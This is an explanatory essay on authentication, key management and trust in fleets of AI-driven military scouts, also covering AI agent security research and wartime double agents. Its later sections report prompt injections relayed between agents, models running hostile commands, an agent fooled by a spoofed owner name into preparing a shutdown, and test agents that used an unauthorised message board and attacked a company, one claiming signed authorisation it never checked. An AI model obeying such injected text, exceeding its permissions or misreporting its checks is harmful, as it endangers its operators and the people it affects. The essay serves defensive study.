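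Fine-tuning can even reduce variety. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different attacks it took to compromise every model in a group. The average was 5.4 for eight models from five developers. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on the outputs of one stronger model, and to 3.8 after training on a second model's outputs. In a less varied group of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. A force that fine-tunes different models on the same military data might lose variety in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

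Models can also share weaknesses that don't come from their weights. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI systems using the same surrounding software and standing instructions share the same openings for prompt injection. Varying the instructions takes little effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends varying both models and prompts where agents vote, and hiding the agents' first answers from one another so that they don't follow the first to answer.

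### What uniformity buys

An army can afford to train a second model. In earlier work cited by Chang and colleagues, training a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 processor-hours, or about six days on 100 processors. The larger cost comes after training, because each new model may need its own security testing.

If one team can test and release one updated model a week, a uniform force gets new weights every seven days, too often for an enemy that again needs 12 days to recover a unit and find an attack. With ten designs, each gets an update only every 70 days, so for more than 80% of the time the same enemy would have a working attack against any design it captured. Splitting the testing among ten designs may also leave more flaws in each, which would raise the average loss.

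Identical units that lose contact can also predict one another, if they know enough of each other's context. Units in a mixed fleet can still do this to some extent, since language models make much more similar choices than people do, even when they aren't rewarded for agreeing (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026)). Identical units are also easier to check. If 417 behaves oddly, its commanders can give the same inputs to an identical copy and compare the results, whereas a different model might disagree even if nothing is wrong with 417.

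A small force that can update every week and needs nearly all its units is probably better off with one well-tested model. Using several models is more useful to a large force that can absorb losses, whose units fly for months on old weights, or whose enemy has already captured a copy. Two or three separately trained designs probably give most of the benefit, as long as each sector has units of more than one design. Otherwise a single trick could still disable every unit in a sector.

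## How do units recognise one another, and what happens when one holding keys is captured?

Whether a fleet runs one model or ten, its units have to tell their own side's messages from the enemy's, mostly over radio. Sentries have long used passwords for this. Modern radios use more elaborate methods, each of which fixes a weakness in a simpler one.

### From passwords to certificates

American paratroopers in Normandy in June 1944 challenged strangers in the dark with the word "flash" and expected the answer "thunder". A password needs no equipment, but anyone who overhears it can use it. Radio makes this worse, because an enemy can replay a coded signal without understanding it. An enemy can also replay signed satellite signals. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) gives the example of a car key that always sends the same signal, so a thief who records it once can open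 the car at any time. If the key instead encrypts the current time, an old recording no longer works, but the key and the car both need accurate clocks.

*Identification friend or foe* (IFF), which air forces have used since the Second World War, can avoid the need for clocks by using a challenge and a response. A fighter sends an approaching bomber a random number *N* that it will never use again. The bomber encrypts the number with a key *K* that all friendly aircraft share and returns

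*reply = E(K, N)*

The fighter does the same calculation and compares the results. The key is never transmitted, and an enemy who records a reply can't use it to answer the next number.

An enemy can still pass this test without the key, according to a University of Cambridge lecture (2025). The enemy bomber receives the fighter's number and sends it to the fighter's wingman as its own challenge. The wingman returns the correct answer, and the bomber passes it back to the fighter. The fighter could detect the detour by timing the reply. If the wingman is 30 kilometres from the bomber, the signal travels an extra 60 kilometres and arrives 200 microseconds late. This works only if genuine sets always take almost exactly the same time to answer.

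Answering a challenge reveals where an aircraft is. Late in the Second World War, British night fighters used a device called Perfectos to trigger the identification friend or foe (IFF) sets of German night fighters and home in on their replies. German crews could switch their sets off, but then their own anti-aircraft gunners might mistake them for the enemy. A safer set answers only after checking that the challenge comes from a friend.

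IFF establishes only that an aircraft is friendly, but orders and reports also need protection against tampering. Units that share a key can add a *tag* to each message, a short number that they compute from the message and the key. An enemy who changes a word can't compute the new tag without the key, and a running count in each message lets the receiver detect replays. But any unit that can check a tag can also make one, so an enemy who has taken the fleet key from 417 can pose as headquarters.

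*Digital signatures* solve this problem by giving each sender two related keys. The sender signs with a private key that it never shares, and others check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Every scout can then verify an order from headquarters, but an enemy who captured all 1,000 scouts couldn't forge a signed order.

The scouts also need to know whose public key they are using, since an enemy could create its own pair of keys and announce the public one as 417's. Headquarters can prevent this by issuing a *certificate*, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to scout 417 until a certain date. Each scout leaves base with headquarters' public key, so it can check the certificate of a scout it has never met, even without a radio link to headquarters.

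Signatures once took too much energy for small devices. *A Key-Management Scheme for Distributed Sensor Networks* (Eschenauer and Gligor, 2002) cites measurements from a mid-range processor of the time, on which one signature used about 8,000 times as much energy as encrypting the same amount of data. A scout that can run a large AI model has far more computing power than it needs for signatures, but they still lengthen its messages, which matters when jamming limits how much data it can send.

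### What a valid key proves

A correct signature under 417's key proves that the signer could use that key, but not whose side the signer is on. The enemy may have copied the key from 417's memory, or may be holding the working scout and letting it sign reports about a scene staged in a laboratory. The signature will also be valid if 417 is still flying but has obeyed a painted instruction.

Human armies have the same problem with a traitor who knows the password, but comrades may also recognise his face or notice him behaving strangely. Identical scouts look and sound alike, so 418 has to judge 417 by its key and its behaviour.

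### The papers from U-110

The German navy encrypted its radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose key was the settings that operators changed daily from printed lists. Submarines could not easily collect new lists at sea, so they carried enough for a whole patrol.

On 9 May 1941 British escorts forced the submarine U-110 to the surface in the North Atlantic. The crew abandoned it, expecting it to sink. A party from HMS Bulldog spent hours carrying off its Enigma machine and papers, including a code book for short signals and the special settings for officers' messages. The submarine sank under tow the next day. The British had hurried the survivors below decks so they would not learn of the boarding and mention it in letters home.

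The British also seized lists of ordinary daily settings from two German weather ships that May and June. During June and July, British codebreakers read much of the German navy's traffic almost as soon as its recipients did. By the time the captured lists expired, the codebreakers had learned enough about the parts of the system that rarely changed that they could work out most new settings themselves, usually within a few days.

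The German navy could have changed its Enigma settings early if it had known of the capture, but it believed that U-110 had sunk with its secret materials aboard. When it later investigated its losses, it kept concluding that Enigma was secure. After the US Navy captured U-505 in June 1944, it held the crew in a camp in Louisiana without Red Cross visits so that Germany would keep believing the submarine had sunk.

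### One key, many keys or a ring of keys

The damage from a captured unit's keys depends on how the force distributed them. If the whole fleet shares one key, a single capture exposes every link. Headquarters can't replace the key by sending a new one encrypted under the old one, because the enemy would read that message too. It needs a separate key for each unit to send the replacement securely, or the units have to return to base to get it.

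At the other extreme, every pair of scouts can have its own key. In a fleet of *n* scouts, each one stores *n* − 1 keys and the fleet uses

*n(n − 1) / 2*

different keys, or 499,500 for 1,000 scouts. If the enemy captures 417, it can read the messages that 417 sends and receives, but no messages between other scouts.

Eschenauer and Gligor wanted something between the two for networks of perhaps 10,000 cheap, battery-powered sensors scattered over hostile ground. Some had only a few kilobytes of memory, too little for thousands of keys. In their scheme, the owner generates a large pool of *P* keys and loads a random selection of *k* keys, called a *key ring*, into each sensor. Two neighbours find out which keys they share and use one of them. If they share none, they exchange a new key through other sensors that already have secure links.

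The chance that two units share at least one key is

*1 − ((P − k)!)² / (P! × (P − 2k)!)*

If each unit holds 83 keys drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, two units have a 50% chance of sharing at least one. Eschenauer and Gligor say that 75 keys are enough, but their formula gives 43% for 75.

An enemy who captures one unit gets 83 of the 10,000 keys, or 0.83% of the pool. The expected share of the other units' links that *x* captures expose is

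*1 − (1 − k/P)ˣ*

because each captured ring has a *1 − k/P* chance of missing any particular key. This version of the formula comes from Chan, Perrig and Song (2003), in *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks*. Ten captures expose about 8% of the other links, fifty about 34% and a hundred about 57%.

| For 1,000 scouts | Keys in each scout | Other links exposed by 1 capture | Other links exposed by 50 captures |
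|---|---|---|---|
| One fleet key | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| A key for each pair | 999 | 0% | 0% |
| Rings of 83 from 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% | 34% |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network. Fifty captures expose a third of the links in a fleet of 100,000, just as in a fleet of 1,000, so key rings become less safe as a force grows and loses more units. An enemy can also expose more links than the formula predicts by choosing which units to capture. In the simplest version of the scheme, units broadcast the reference numbers of their keys so that neighbours can find matches. Chan and colleagues point out that an eavesdropper could use these numbers to find the units whose rings together cover the most of the pool.

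They also proposed making each link depend on several shared keys instead of one. The two units combine all the keys they share into a new key, so the enemy needs every one of those keys to read the link. With rings of 200 keys and a one-in-three chance that two units can connect, requiring at least two shared keys cut the exposure after 50 captures from 9.52% to 4.74%.

To keep the same chance of connecting, though, the owner has to shrink the pool, so each captured ring contains a larger share of it. By Chan and colleagues' formula, the stricter rule starts to expose more links than the original scheme after about 125 captures. They still consider it worthwhile, because an enemy can pass off a few captures as radio failures but has trouble hiding a hundred.

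Another refinement keeps the same key pool but has two units that already share a link send each other pieces of a new key through several common neighbours. An enemy has to intercept the original link and all of these routes to learn the new key. If it has a 10% chance of reading any given link, three such routes cut its chance of learning the key to about 1 in 1,458. Setting up the links this way takes roughly ten times as much radio traffic.

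A scout like 417 no longer needs a key ring to save memory, because 999 keys of 16 bytes each take up 16 kilobytes, while even a fairly small language model takes up several gigabytes. Two scouts with certificates can also agree on a new key when they meet, without sharing any secret in advance. Key rings now make more sense for very cheap sensors or munitions that the force scatters by the thousand.

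### Cloned units

An enemy that has copied 417's keys can load them into a hundred of its own drones. Parno, Perrig and Gligor (2005) warn in *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* that such clones can inject false data or suppress genuine reports. The clones also spread suspicious behaviour over many machines, so that none does enough to attract attention.

Neighbours alone can't detect clones that are far apart, since each group sees only one scout 417. If every unit reported its neighbours and their positions to headquarters, headquarters could easily spot a scout in two places at once, but the enemy could jam those reports.

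Parno and colleagues instead have each unit broadcast a signed statement of its position from time to time. Its neighbours check that the position is plausible and send copies to randomly chosen units elsewhere, which act as witnesses. A witness that receives two statements signed as 417 that give different positions sends both to the whole network. Each unit can then verify the two signatures for itself and stop dealing with every unit using the identity 417, including the original.

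If each statement reaches *w* witnesses in a network of *n* units, and *L* machines in different places use the same identity, the chance of detecting them is at least about

*1 − e^(−(w²/n) × L(L − 1)/2)*

In a network of 10,000 units where each position statement goes to 100 random witnesses, the chance of detecting cloning is 63% with one clone and 95% with two. Each statement reaches only 1% of the units, but two random groups of 100 have a good chance of sharing a member, which then receives both conflicting statements. Another version sends fewer messages by also storing the statement in every unit along the route to a witness, so that the conflict is detected wherever two routes cross. In simulations, five routes from each position produced a crossing 95% of the time.

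These calculations assume that units barely move during a check, as is true of ground sensors. Drones do move, so two positions are suspicious only if no drone could have flown between them in the time available. At 180 kilometres an hour, a scout covers 15 kilometres in five minutes, so clones that work within a few kilometres of one another and take turns broadcasting could look like a single scout. Satellite spoofing that suddenly shifts the computed positions of a whole group could also make genuine scouts look like clones, and the positions of the neighbours checking their statements would be wrong by the same distance. The enemy can also use the broadcasts to locate the units.

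Giving each pair of units its own key was supposed to let any unit verify who it was talking to, but *A Collusion Attack on Pairwise Key Predistribution Schemes for Distributed Sensor Networks* (Moore, 2006) shows that this fails if the enemy pools the keys of the units it has captured. One captured unit can then use another's keys to pose as that unit wherever its own identity does not work.

In Moore's simulation of 1,000 units, each unit had about 60 neighbours, and any two units had a one-in-four chance of sharing a key. An enemy that captured 2% of the units and pooled their keys controlled 27% of the channels around them, and one that captured 5% controlled about half. The enemy still could not read any messages between two honest units. Moore concludes that holding a key is inadequate proof of identity.

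### Revocation by commander, by vote and by expiry

A force that discovers a capture can tell its units to stop accepting the captured keys. This is called *revocation*. In Eschenauer and Gligor's scheme, a controller broadcasts a signed list of the keys on the captured ring, and every unit deletes any that it holds. With rings of 83 keys from a pool of 10,000, each remaining unit loses less than one key per revocation on average. But after 50 revocations a third of the pool is gone, and the chance that two units share a key falls from 50% to about 37%. Certificates avoid this loss, because headquarters can revoke 417's certificate without affecting any other scout's.

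Revocation by a commander is safe as long as the signing key stays secret, but it depends on a radio link from the commander to every unit. Chan and colleagues designed a faster method in which neighbours vote. Each unit that shares a key with 417 carries a vote against it. Once a set number of votes has been broadcast, usually five or fewer, the units that share keys with 417 delete those keys. A unit can only use its vote after it has been in direct contact with 417, so an enemy who reads a captured unit's memory can't cast its votes across the whole network.

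The enemy can still abuse the voting system. It could surround a captured unit with others it controls, or let the unit misbehave in front of too few witnesses to reach the threshold. Chan, Gligor and colleagues (2005), in *On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks*, warn that captured units could also expel honest ones while following the voting rules. In Moore's simulation, an enemy that pooled the keys of 5% of the units could cast about half the votes, which suggests this would be easy. The 2003 design was meant only as a quick first response, with revocation by a commander as a backup.

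Other designs penalise the accuser as well as the accused. In *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks*, Moore, Clulow and colleagues consider letting a single unit expel a suspect if the accuser also gives up its own place in the network. In *Zigzag*, Chen, Patankar and colleagues study a milder rule for tactical networks that temporarily suspends trust in both units. These rules let a lone witness act at once, and an enemy that uses a captured unit to expel an honest one loses the captured unit too.

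Keys can also expire, which stops a captured unit even if nobody notices the capture. Certificates can have an end date, and in the main proposal by Moore and colleagues, each unit must regularly get its neighbours' approval to stay in the network.

British agents in occupied Europe carried keys printed on silk, which they could cut away and burn. An agent who burned each key after using it left a captor only the unused ones. Software can similarly compute a new key from the old one every hour, using a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and then erase the old key. An enemy who captures the current key can't decrypt earlier messages that it recorded, but it can compute every later key. Expiry and revocation protect future messages.

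### Between capture and revocation

A captor can use 417's keys until the force notices the capture and the warning reaches the other units. *Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network* notes that a unit that seldom connects to the fixed network can't be sure it has the latest list of revoked certificates, so strictly it should not trust any certificate it is shown. But soldiers cut off from headquarters may need to talk to one another more than they need reliable proof of identity.

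Suppose jamming cuts 418 off from headquarters at noon, the enemy captures 417 at one o'clock, and headquarters revokes 417's certificate at two. When a clone of 417 approaches at three, its certificate still looks valid to 418, which has not received the revocation. The clone cannot issue orders as headquarters, but it can report that the bridge is empty or ask 418 for the meeting point. If 418 refuses to deal with anyone until it receives an updated revocation list, the enemy has broken up the group by jamming alone.

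Short-lived certificates limit how long a captor can use a captured unit's keys. If certificates last six hours and capture is equally likely at any point, a captor has three hours on average and six at most. However, a genuine scout that is out of contact for more than six hours will look like an impostor when it returns. Many units also set their clocks by satellite navigation, so an enemy who can spoof the time could make an expired certificate look valid. A scout can guard against this by keeping its own clock running and rejecting any jump of more than a few seconds.

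Several designs from 2025 and 2026 apply these ideas to drones. In *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026), the ground station and all drones share a group key, and the station signs each revocation with a key that only it holds. A captured drone can encrypt a fake revocation with the group key, but the other drones reject it because it lacks the station's signature. After revoking a captured drone, the station leaves it out when distributing the next group key. Until then, the captor can still decrypt broadcasts to the group, including the revocation itself, and so learns that the force has discovered the capture.

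*P3CDA* (2026) covers drones that move between areas under different authorities. Each area keeps a single number that summarises all the drones it currently accepts. Revoking one drone changes the number, so every other drone must update its token to match. An uncaptured drone that misses the update because of jamming would presumably fail its next check.

*TBRD* (2025) uses each set of keys for only one mission, so capturing a drone does not help the enemy impersonate it on later ones. The system is for the identity broadcasts that American rules require of civilian drones. Before take-off, the drone prepares a chain of keys. It can compute each key from the one after it, but not from the one before it. It tags every message with a key it has not yet revealed and broadcasts that key shortly afterwards. A listener who received the message before the key was broadcast knows that only the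 drone could have made the tag.

Compared with digital signatures, the method halved the extra data needed for authentication and cut signing time from 1.2 seconds to 10 milliseconds. In a simulated swarm of four drones, it countered spoofed, replayed and relayed messages that could otherwise disrupt collision avoidance. Those attacks come from outsiders, but a captor who obtained a drone's key chain in flight could send false messages in its name until the mission ended.

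Units that are out of contact with headquarters can still receive revocations from one another. Headquarters signs the revocation list, so any scout can carry a copy and nobody can alter it undetected. A scout that has just left base could give 418 the list when they meet. A clone of 417 can't forge a list that omits 417, but it can withhold the real one, so 418 is safe only if it meets an honest scout with the current list before it meets the clone.

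## Do today's AI agents check who is speaking to them?

Scout 418 can reject every forged signature because ordinary software does the checking. Many commercial groups of language-model agents have no such check. The agents pass work to one another as plain text, and the model that receives a request has to judge whether it is genuine. Researchers have tested how well models do this, and two incidents in 2026 showed how agents handle identity outside the laboratory.

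### The same command from another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents install a hostile program. In July 2025 they tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with a tool for running commands on a computer. They delivered the hostile commands by three routes.

| Route | Models that ran the program |
|---|---|
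| The user asks for it directly | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document that the agent looks up contains it in tiny white text | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| A second agent, which has read such a document, passes it on | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Llama 4 refused a command when a user gave it and ignored it when it appeared in a document, but ran it when another agent sent it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people.

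The percentages make the models look more obedient than they were, because a model counted as vulnerable if it ran the program once in up to 18 tries (six wordings, each run up to three times). The researchers also gave the agents minimal instructions, such as to work "efficiently and securely". Still, the most effective wording in the two-agent test worked on every model.

The experiment does not show that the sender's identity made the difference. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent, and it received the bare command. On the other two routes, the command came with demands for immediate action or instructions to ignore what the model knew, which may have made some models more cautious.

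The attack's success also depended on what the agent's tools could do. When the researchers gave three of the models only a tool that checks whether another computer is reachable, the attack still worked if the command came from a user or a document. It failed between agents because the second agent used only the computer's address. With a file-search tool that can also run commands, the attack succeeded again on all three models.

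### Changing only the name

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to isolating identity. In each of its 1,890 tasks, one agent, the *orchestrator*, had to get a job done through four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, which could give the subagent's model, its quality tier, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. The researchers could change the labels without changing the models behind them. The eight orchestrators included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

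The orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's advice in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that advice governed the action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

When another subagent contradicted harmful advice, the orchestrators still kept to that advice in 72.0% of cases on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100% across 16 combinations of model and surrounding software. This average is less certain than the label results, since the researchers list only 760 of their 27,826 runs under this kind of failure. Another AI model scored the runs, and its scores agreed well but not perfectly with those of human experts.

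Corrections were less effective when they came from a subagent in the orchestrator's own model family. The harmful advice remained the preferred answer in 24.0% of tasks after such a correction, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. In a fleet that runs one model, every correction comes from the orchestrator's own family.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows that a false name can be enough to fool an agent. A tester messaged an agent on the chat service Discord after changing their display name to that of the agent's owner. In the channel where the tester had already been asking for private information, the agent checked the account's permanent ID number and refused. The tester then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier exchange, and it accepted the name and began preparing a shutdown.

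The agent's suspicion was in its context for one channel and did not carry over to the other. The study suggests writing the owner's permanent number into the agent's standing instructions, which the agent sees in every channel. An impostor that 417 has caught could likewise move on to 418, unless 417 manages to warn 418.

### How an instruction travels

An enemy who compromises one agent in a group can use it to compromise the others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how the compromised agent writes the hostile instruction into its normal output, the next agent reads that output and follows it, and so on. Encrypting or signing the messages does not help, because the attacker never touches the links between the agents and each message really does come from its stated sender.

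In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, researchers put one altered image into one agent in a simulated population, and it spread to more than a million others through repeated exchanges between agents. If every agent that holds the image passes it to one new agent per round, the number of agents holding it doubles each round and reaches 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, after 20 rounds.

Real agents would often ignore the instruction or lose it. Let *q* be the average number of new agents that each affected one converts per round, and *r* the share of affected agents that drop the instruction per round, for example because their software clears their context. While most agents are still unaffected, the number affected after *t* rounds is about

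*(1 + q − r)ᵗ*

With *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0, the instruction takes 145 rounds to reach a million units. If *r* is larger than *q*, it dies out. A fleet can therefore stop the spread without making each unit immune, by clearing contexts often or by limiting what units can tell one another. For example, a scout that can send only a vehicle count can't pass on the instruction.

More capable models do not necessarily have a lower *q*. Lupinacci and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which hostile prompts copied themselves from agent to agent, and more capable models carried out the attacks more effectively. That experiment predates the recent gains in resistance to injected text.

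### Scoring the message

A model that cannot tell who is speaking might still detect a bad message. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, score each message on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. They built more than 20,000 sample messages, each failing on just one of these or none, and recorded how strongly the model's attention weights focused on each message. Bad messages tended to draw more attention, and each kind of fault produced a somewhat different pattern. The researchers trained six small statistical models to recognise these patterns, and the system blocks a message if any of the six scores is above its limit.

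When He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the messages on the same six qualities, its ratings separated good messages from bad ones much less clearly than their method did, and sometimes not at all. They report that the full system makes groups of agents considerably more robust against hostile messages.

Blocking on any one of six scores has a price. If each score wrongly blocked 5% of good messages, and these errors were independent, the system would block about a quarter of all good messages. He and colleagues choose each limit to maximise

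*bad caught + good passed − good blocked − bad missed*

where each term is a share of the bad or of the good messages. This equals twice the difference between the share of bad messages caught and the share of good messages blocked, so it takes no account of how rare bad messages are. As with AttnLocate, false alarms could far outnumber real attacks.

A more basic problem is that none of the six qualities concerns the sender. "The bridge is empty" is clear, relevant and grammatical whether 417 or the enemy sends it, and the model cannot check whether it is true.

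The system also records how often each agent's messages fail, so that operators can isolate an agent that keeps sending bad ones. The record is reliable only if each message comes from the agent it names. A clone with 417's key would inherit 417's good record, and an enemy who could post under 418's name could ruin 418's record.

### Moltbook's tokens

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in early 2026 and had more than 1.5 million registered accounts after about two weeks. Many belonged to personal assistants that could also read their owners' email and files. The site identified each agent by its *token*, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. Unlike a private signing key, a token is held by both the agent and the site, so a thief can steal it from either.

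Tran (2026) reports in *Lessons from Moltbook*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that the security company Wiz found about 1.5 million of these tokens exposed in Moltbook's database. Anyone who had them could post, edit and delete as almost any agent on the site, and plant instructions for other agents to read. Wiz showed that this was possible, not that anyone had done it, and Moltbook has since closed the gap. In a military fleet, a similar flaw could let an enemy impersonate almost every unit through one badly protected computer in the rear, without capturing any of them.

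Genuine tokens would not have shown who was speaking either. The exposed data linked the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. One person could make a view look popular by having dozens of valid accounts agree. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*, and checking each account separately does not reveal it.

Tran also cites a count of 506 prompt injections on the site in its first 72 hours, most of them by one actor. The count does not show how many agents obeyed.

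### Nineteen keys on a message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 of the agents had been using a shared message board without OpenAI's permission. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It counts about 63,000 messages on the board, not including files.

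The board did not check names, so any agent could post under any other's. For most of the incident the agents worked together anyway. On the morning of 13 July, an agent said it had accidentally posted under another agent's name, apparently after confusing the two, and had set off something it did not intend. Another agent noted in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone" and that a message might be a malicious fake.

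One of the agents coordinating the others then posted a public key next to its name and began to sign its messages. A second agent copied the idea and planned to sign only high-stakes approvals. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. These made up 0.7% of the board's messages, but that share understates adoption because signing began on the last day that METR studied, after most of the messages had been sent.

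METR found that some recipients verified the signature on the first signed message. One of them later verified a signed plan and a signed question, and told the board that it had done so. Another agent asked itself whether it should verify a signature, observed that the message looked signed, and went ahead without checking. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. METR does not say what share of recipients checked, and it relied on AI models to search most of the records.

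Even careful checking proved little, because no authority had vouched for the keys. The agents were using *trust on first use*, in which a reader accepts the first key it sees under a name and afterwards accepts only that key. Administrators have long logged in to remote computers this way. The method shows that a later message comes from whoever posted the original key, but not who that was.

If an impostor posts a key under someone else's name before the real owner does, every reader will take the impostor for the owner. An agent that joins late and finds two keys under one name has no one to ask which is genuine. If a thief copies a key, the owner can warn the others only with a message that the thief could have signed too.

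Scouts avoid this problem because their headquarters issues them certificates, but units from two allied forces would face it, as the agents on the board do, if their headquarters had never exchanged public keys.

### Agent identity in late 2026

Agents from different companies increasingly find one another through shared protocols, such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025. Each agent publishes an *Agent Card* describing its identity and capabilities. Mao and colleagues cite a 2026 security test in which forged cards led agents to choose the wrong partner.

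*Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) recommends stronger forms of identity. Each agent would have a *decentralised identifier*, which it controls with its own keys and lists in a public registry, and signed credentials that state facts about it, such as who owns it. These would do much the same job as a scout's certificate, but no single headquarters would have to issue them.

Basic designs for identifying agents were still appearing in October 2026. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a decentralised scheme and lists threats it must handle, including impostors with other agents' credentials, swarms of agents that each have a valid identity, agents that secretly switch to a different model, and agents that exceed their authority or continue after it expires. An army could limit swarms by issuing one certificate per drone, but on the open internet anyone can create another identity.

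Proving identity can also backfire. Mao and colleagues tested three defences with the model MiniMax-M3 in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents. The defences were hiding the labels, certifying them as genuine, and requiring a check before any action. The table gives their score for the harm left at the end, where higher is worse.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels certified | Check before acting |
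|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Certified labels increased the harm in all three harnesses, though only slightly in OpenClaw. The certificate correctly named the harmful subagent's model, which made the subagent more credible but did not reveal its goal. Hiding the labels improved most of the other measures, such as how often the orchestrator missed a risk, but reduced the final harm in only one harness. Checking first increased the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

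An armed force can't simply hide senders' identities, because it needs them to shut out the enemy. Ordinary software could reject any message without a valid signature, then pass the text to the model without the sender's name, so that a trusted name could not make a bad report more convincing. But the model would lose one basis for giving more weight to a report from a unit with a good view of the bridge than to one from a unit without. Mao and colleagues did not test this combination.

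## Can a captured unit be turned, and can a returned one be trusted?

A certificate shows which unit sent a message, but a unit can keep its certificate and still be working for the enemy. Human spies have been used the same way. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each ran networks of *turned agents*, captured agents who kept operating under their captor's direction.

### How Britain ran Germany's spies

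MI5, the British security service, let many of the German spies it caught save their lives by continuing to report to Germany under British control. MI5 counts 120 turned agents. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, mentions about 120 files but adds that many of the cases never developed. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the Twenty Committee, which approved the agents' messages. He wrote the book in 1945 as an official report, claiming that the British had controlled the German spy network in Britain for most of the war.

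An agent had to earn Germany's trust before he could mislead it, so for months or years he sent mostly true reports. The committee met weekly to weigh the harm each true report could do against what the agent might later achieve. When the Germans told an agent to look at a factory, he or a substitute usually went there, so that his report contained what a real spy would have seen. Each agent had his own officer, who kept track of what the agent had claimed and when he should ask for money.

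The officers changed the wording, order and dating of a new agent's messages, hoping to break any warning signal he had not disclosed. They often sent one message and then faked a radio breakdown, which gave them time to question him further.

Germany had few ways to check the reports. After France fell in June 1940, travellers could enter Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal. The British were reading many of the German service's messages, and by July 1942 they had concluded from these that they controlled the whole network, according to HistoryNet. The German officers who had recruited the agents also defended them, because the officers' own prestige depended on the agents. The British once deliberately ran one agent badly to make the others look genuine by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him.

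The system was most useful from 1944. When German flying bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square, the agents exaggerated the number that landed north and west of it, to make the Germans shorten the range further. The V-2 rockets came later, and the Germans could calculate when each one had landed, so the agents reported real hits in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. The average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week over four weeks in early 1945. Another agent reported minefields that did not exist, and after a submarine happened to hit a mine nearby, Germany closed 3,600 square miles of sea to its own submarines.

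The Germans even trusted agents who came back to them. MI5's *Eddie Chapman* describes how the service faked the sabotage of an aircraft factory in January 1943 so that Chapman, a saboteur it had turned, could report it as his own work. The Germans took him back and later sent him to Britain again.

Masterman worried that the Germans might have turned Britain's agents just as successfully. He thought spying in an enemy country in wartime was almost hopeless, but expected agents to do better in occupied countries, where much of the population would help them. Yet Britain lost more than 50 agents in the occupied Netherlands.

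### Eighteen radios in the Netherlands

Britain created the Special Operations Executive (SOE) in 1940 to organise sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. The Germans captured one of its Dutch radio operators, Hubert Lauwers, in March 1942 and made him transmit to London. Time's *Operation North Pole* reports that they stood ready to jam him if he strayed from their text. He could still warn London while sending that text exactly. By his own account, his instructions were to garble every sixteenth letter of a message, so a message without the errors would show that the Germans had caught him.

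London ignored the missing errors and told him to receive another agent, whom the Germans arrested on landing. They called the operation the Englandspiel, or England game. By April 1943 they controlled 18 radio channels to London (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998, *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*). Of the 56 agents SOE had sent by October 1943, German reception parties met 43, and only eight survived. An SOE memo in May 1943 described a complete sabotage organisation of about 420 men, which did not exist. London also told one operator to use his security checks, which revealed to the Germans that the checks existed.

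The checking method was sound. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, noticed in 1941 that a captured operator named Zomer was leaving out his security check, and broke off contact (TracesOfWar's *England game*). The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964) describes another captured operator, Van der Reyden, who called London under German control and got no answer. He also gave the Germans a colleague's code and security check, which helped them catch the colleague.

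SOE had other evidence too. Leo Marks, its head of codes, later said he had noticed that the Dutch messages contained no coding errors, although frightened operators in other countries made them constantly. He then sent a message so badly garbled that only expert codebreakers could have read it, and the supposed agent answered it.

The Dutch section had reasons not to believe any of this. Like the Germans who defended their spies in Britain, its officers were best placed to notice the deception and had the most to lose by admitting it. *Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of the historian M. R. D. Foot's account, also lists pressure for results, poorly trained agents, senior officers occupied with other countries, and a wish to believe anything but the worst. Foot found no evidence for the later theory that London sacrificed the agents as part of a deception. Van der Mandele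 suggests "tunnel vision" and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy was using their radios. The official post-mortem found that officers had doubts as early as July 1942 but never tested them.

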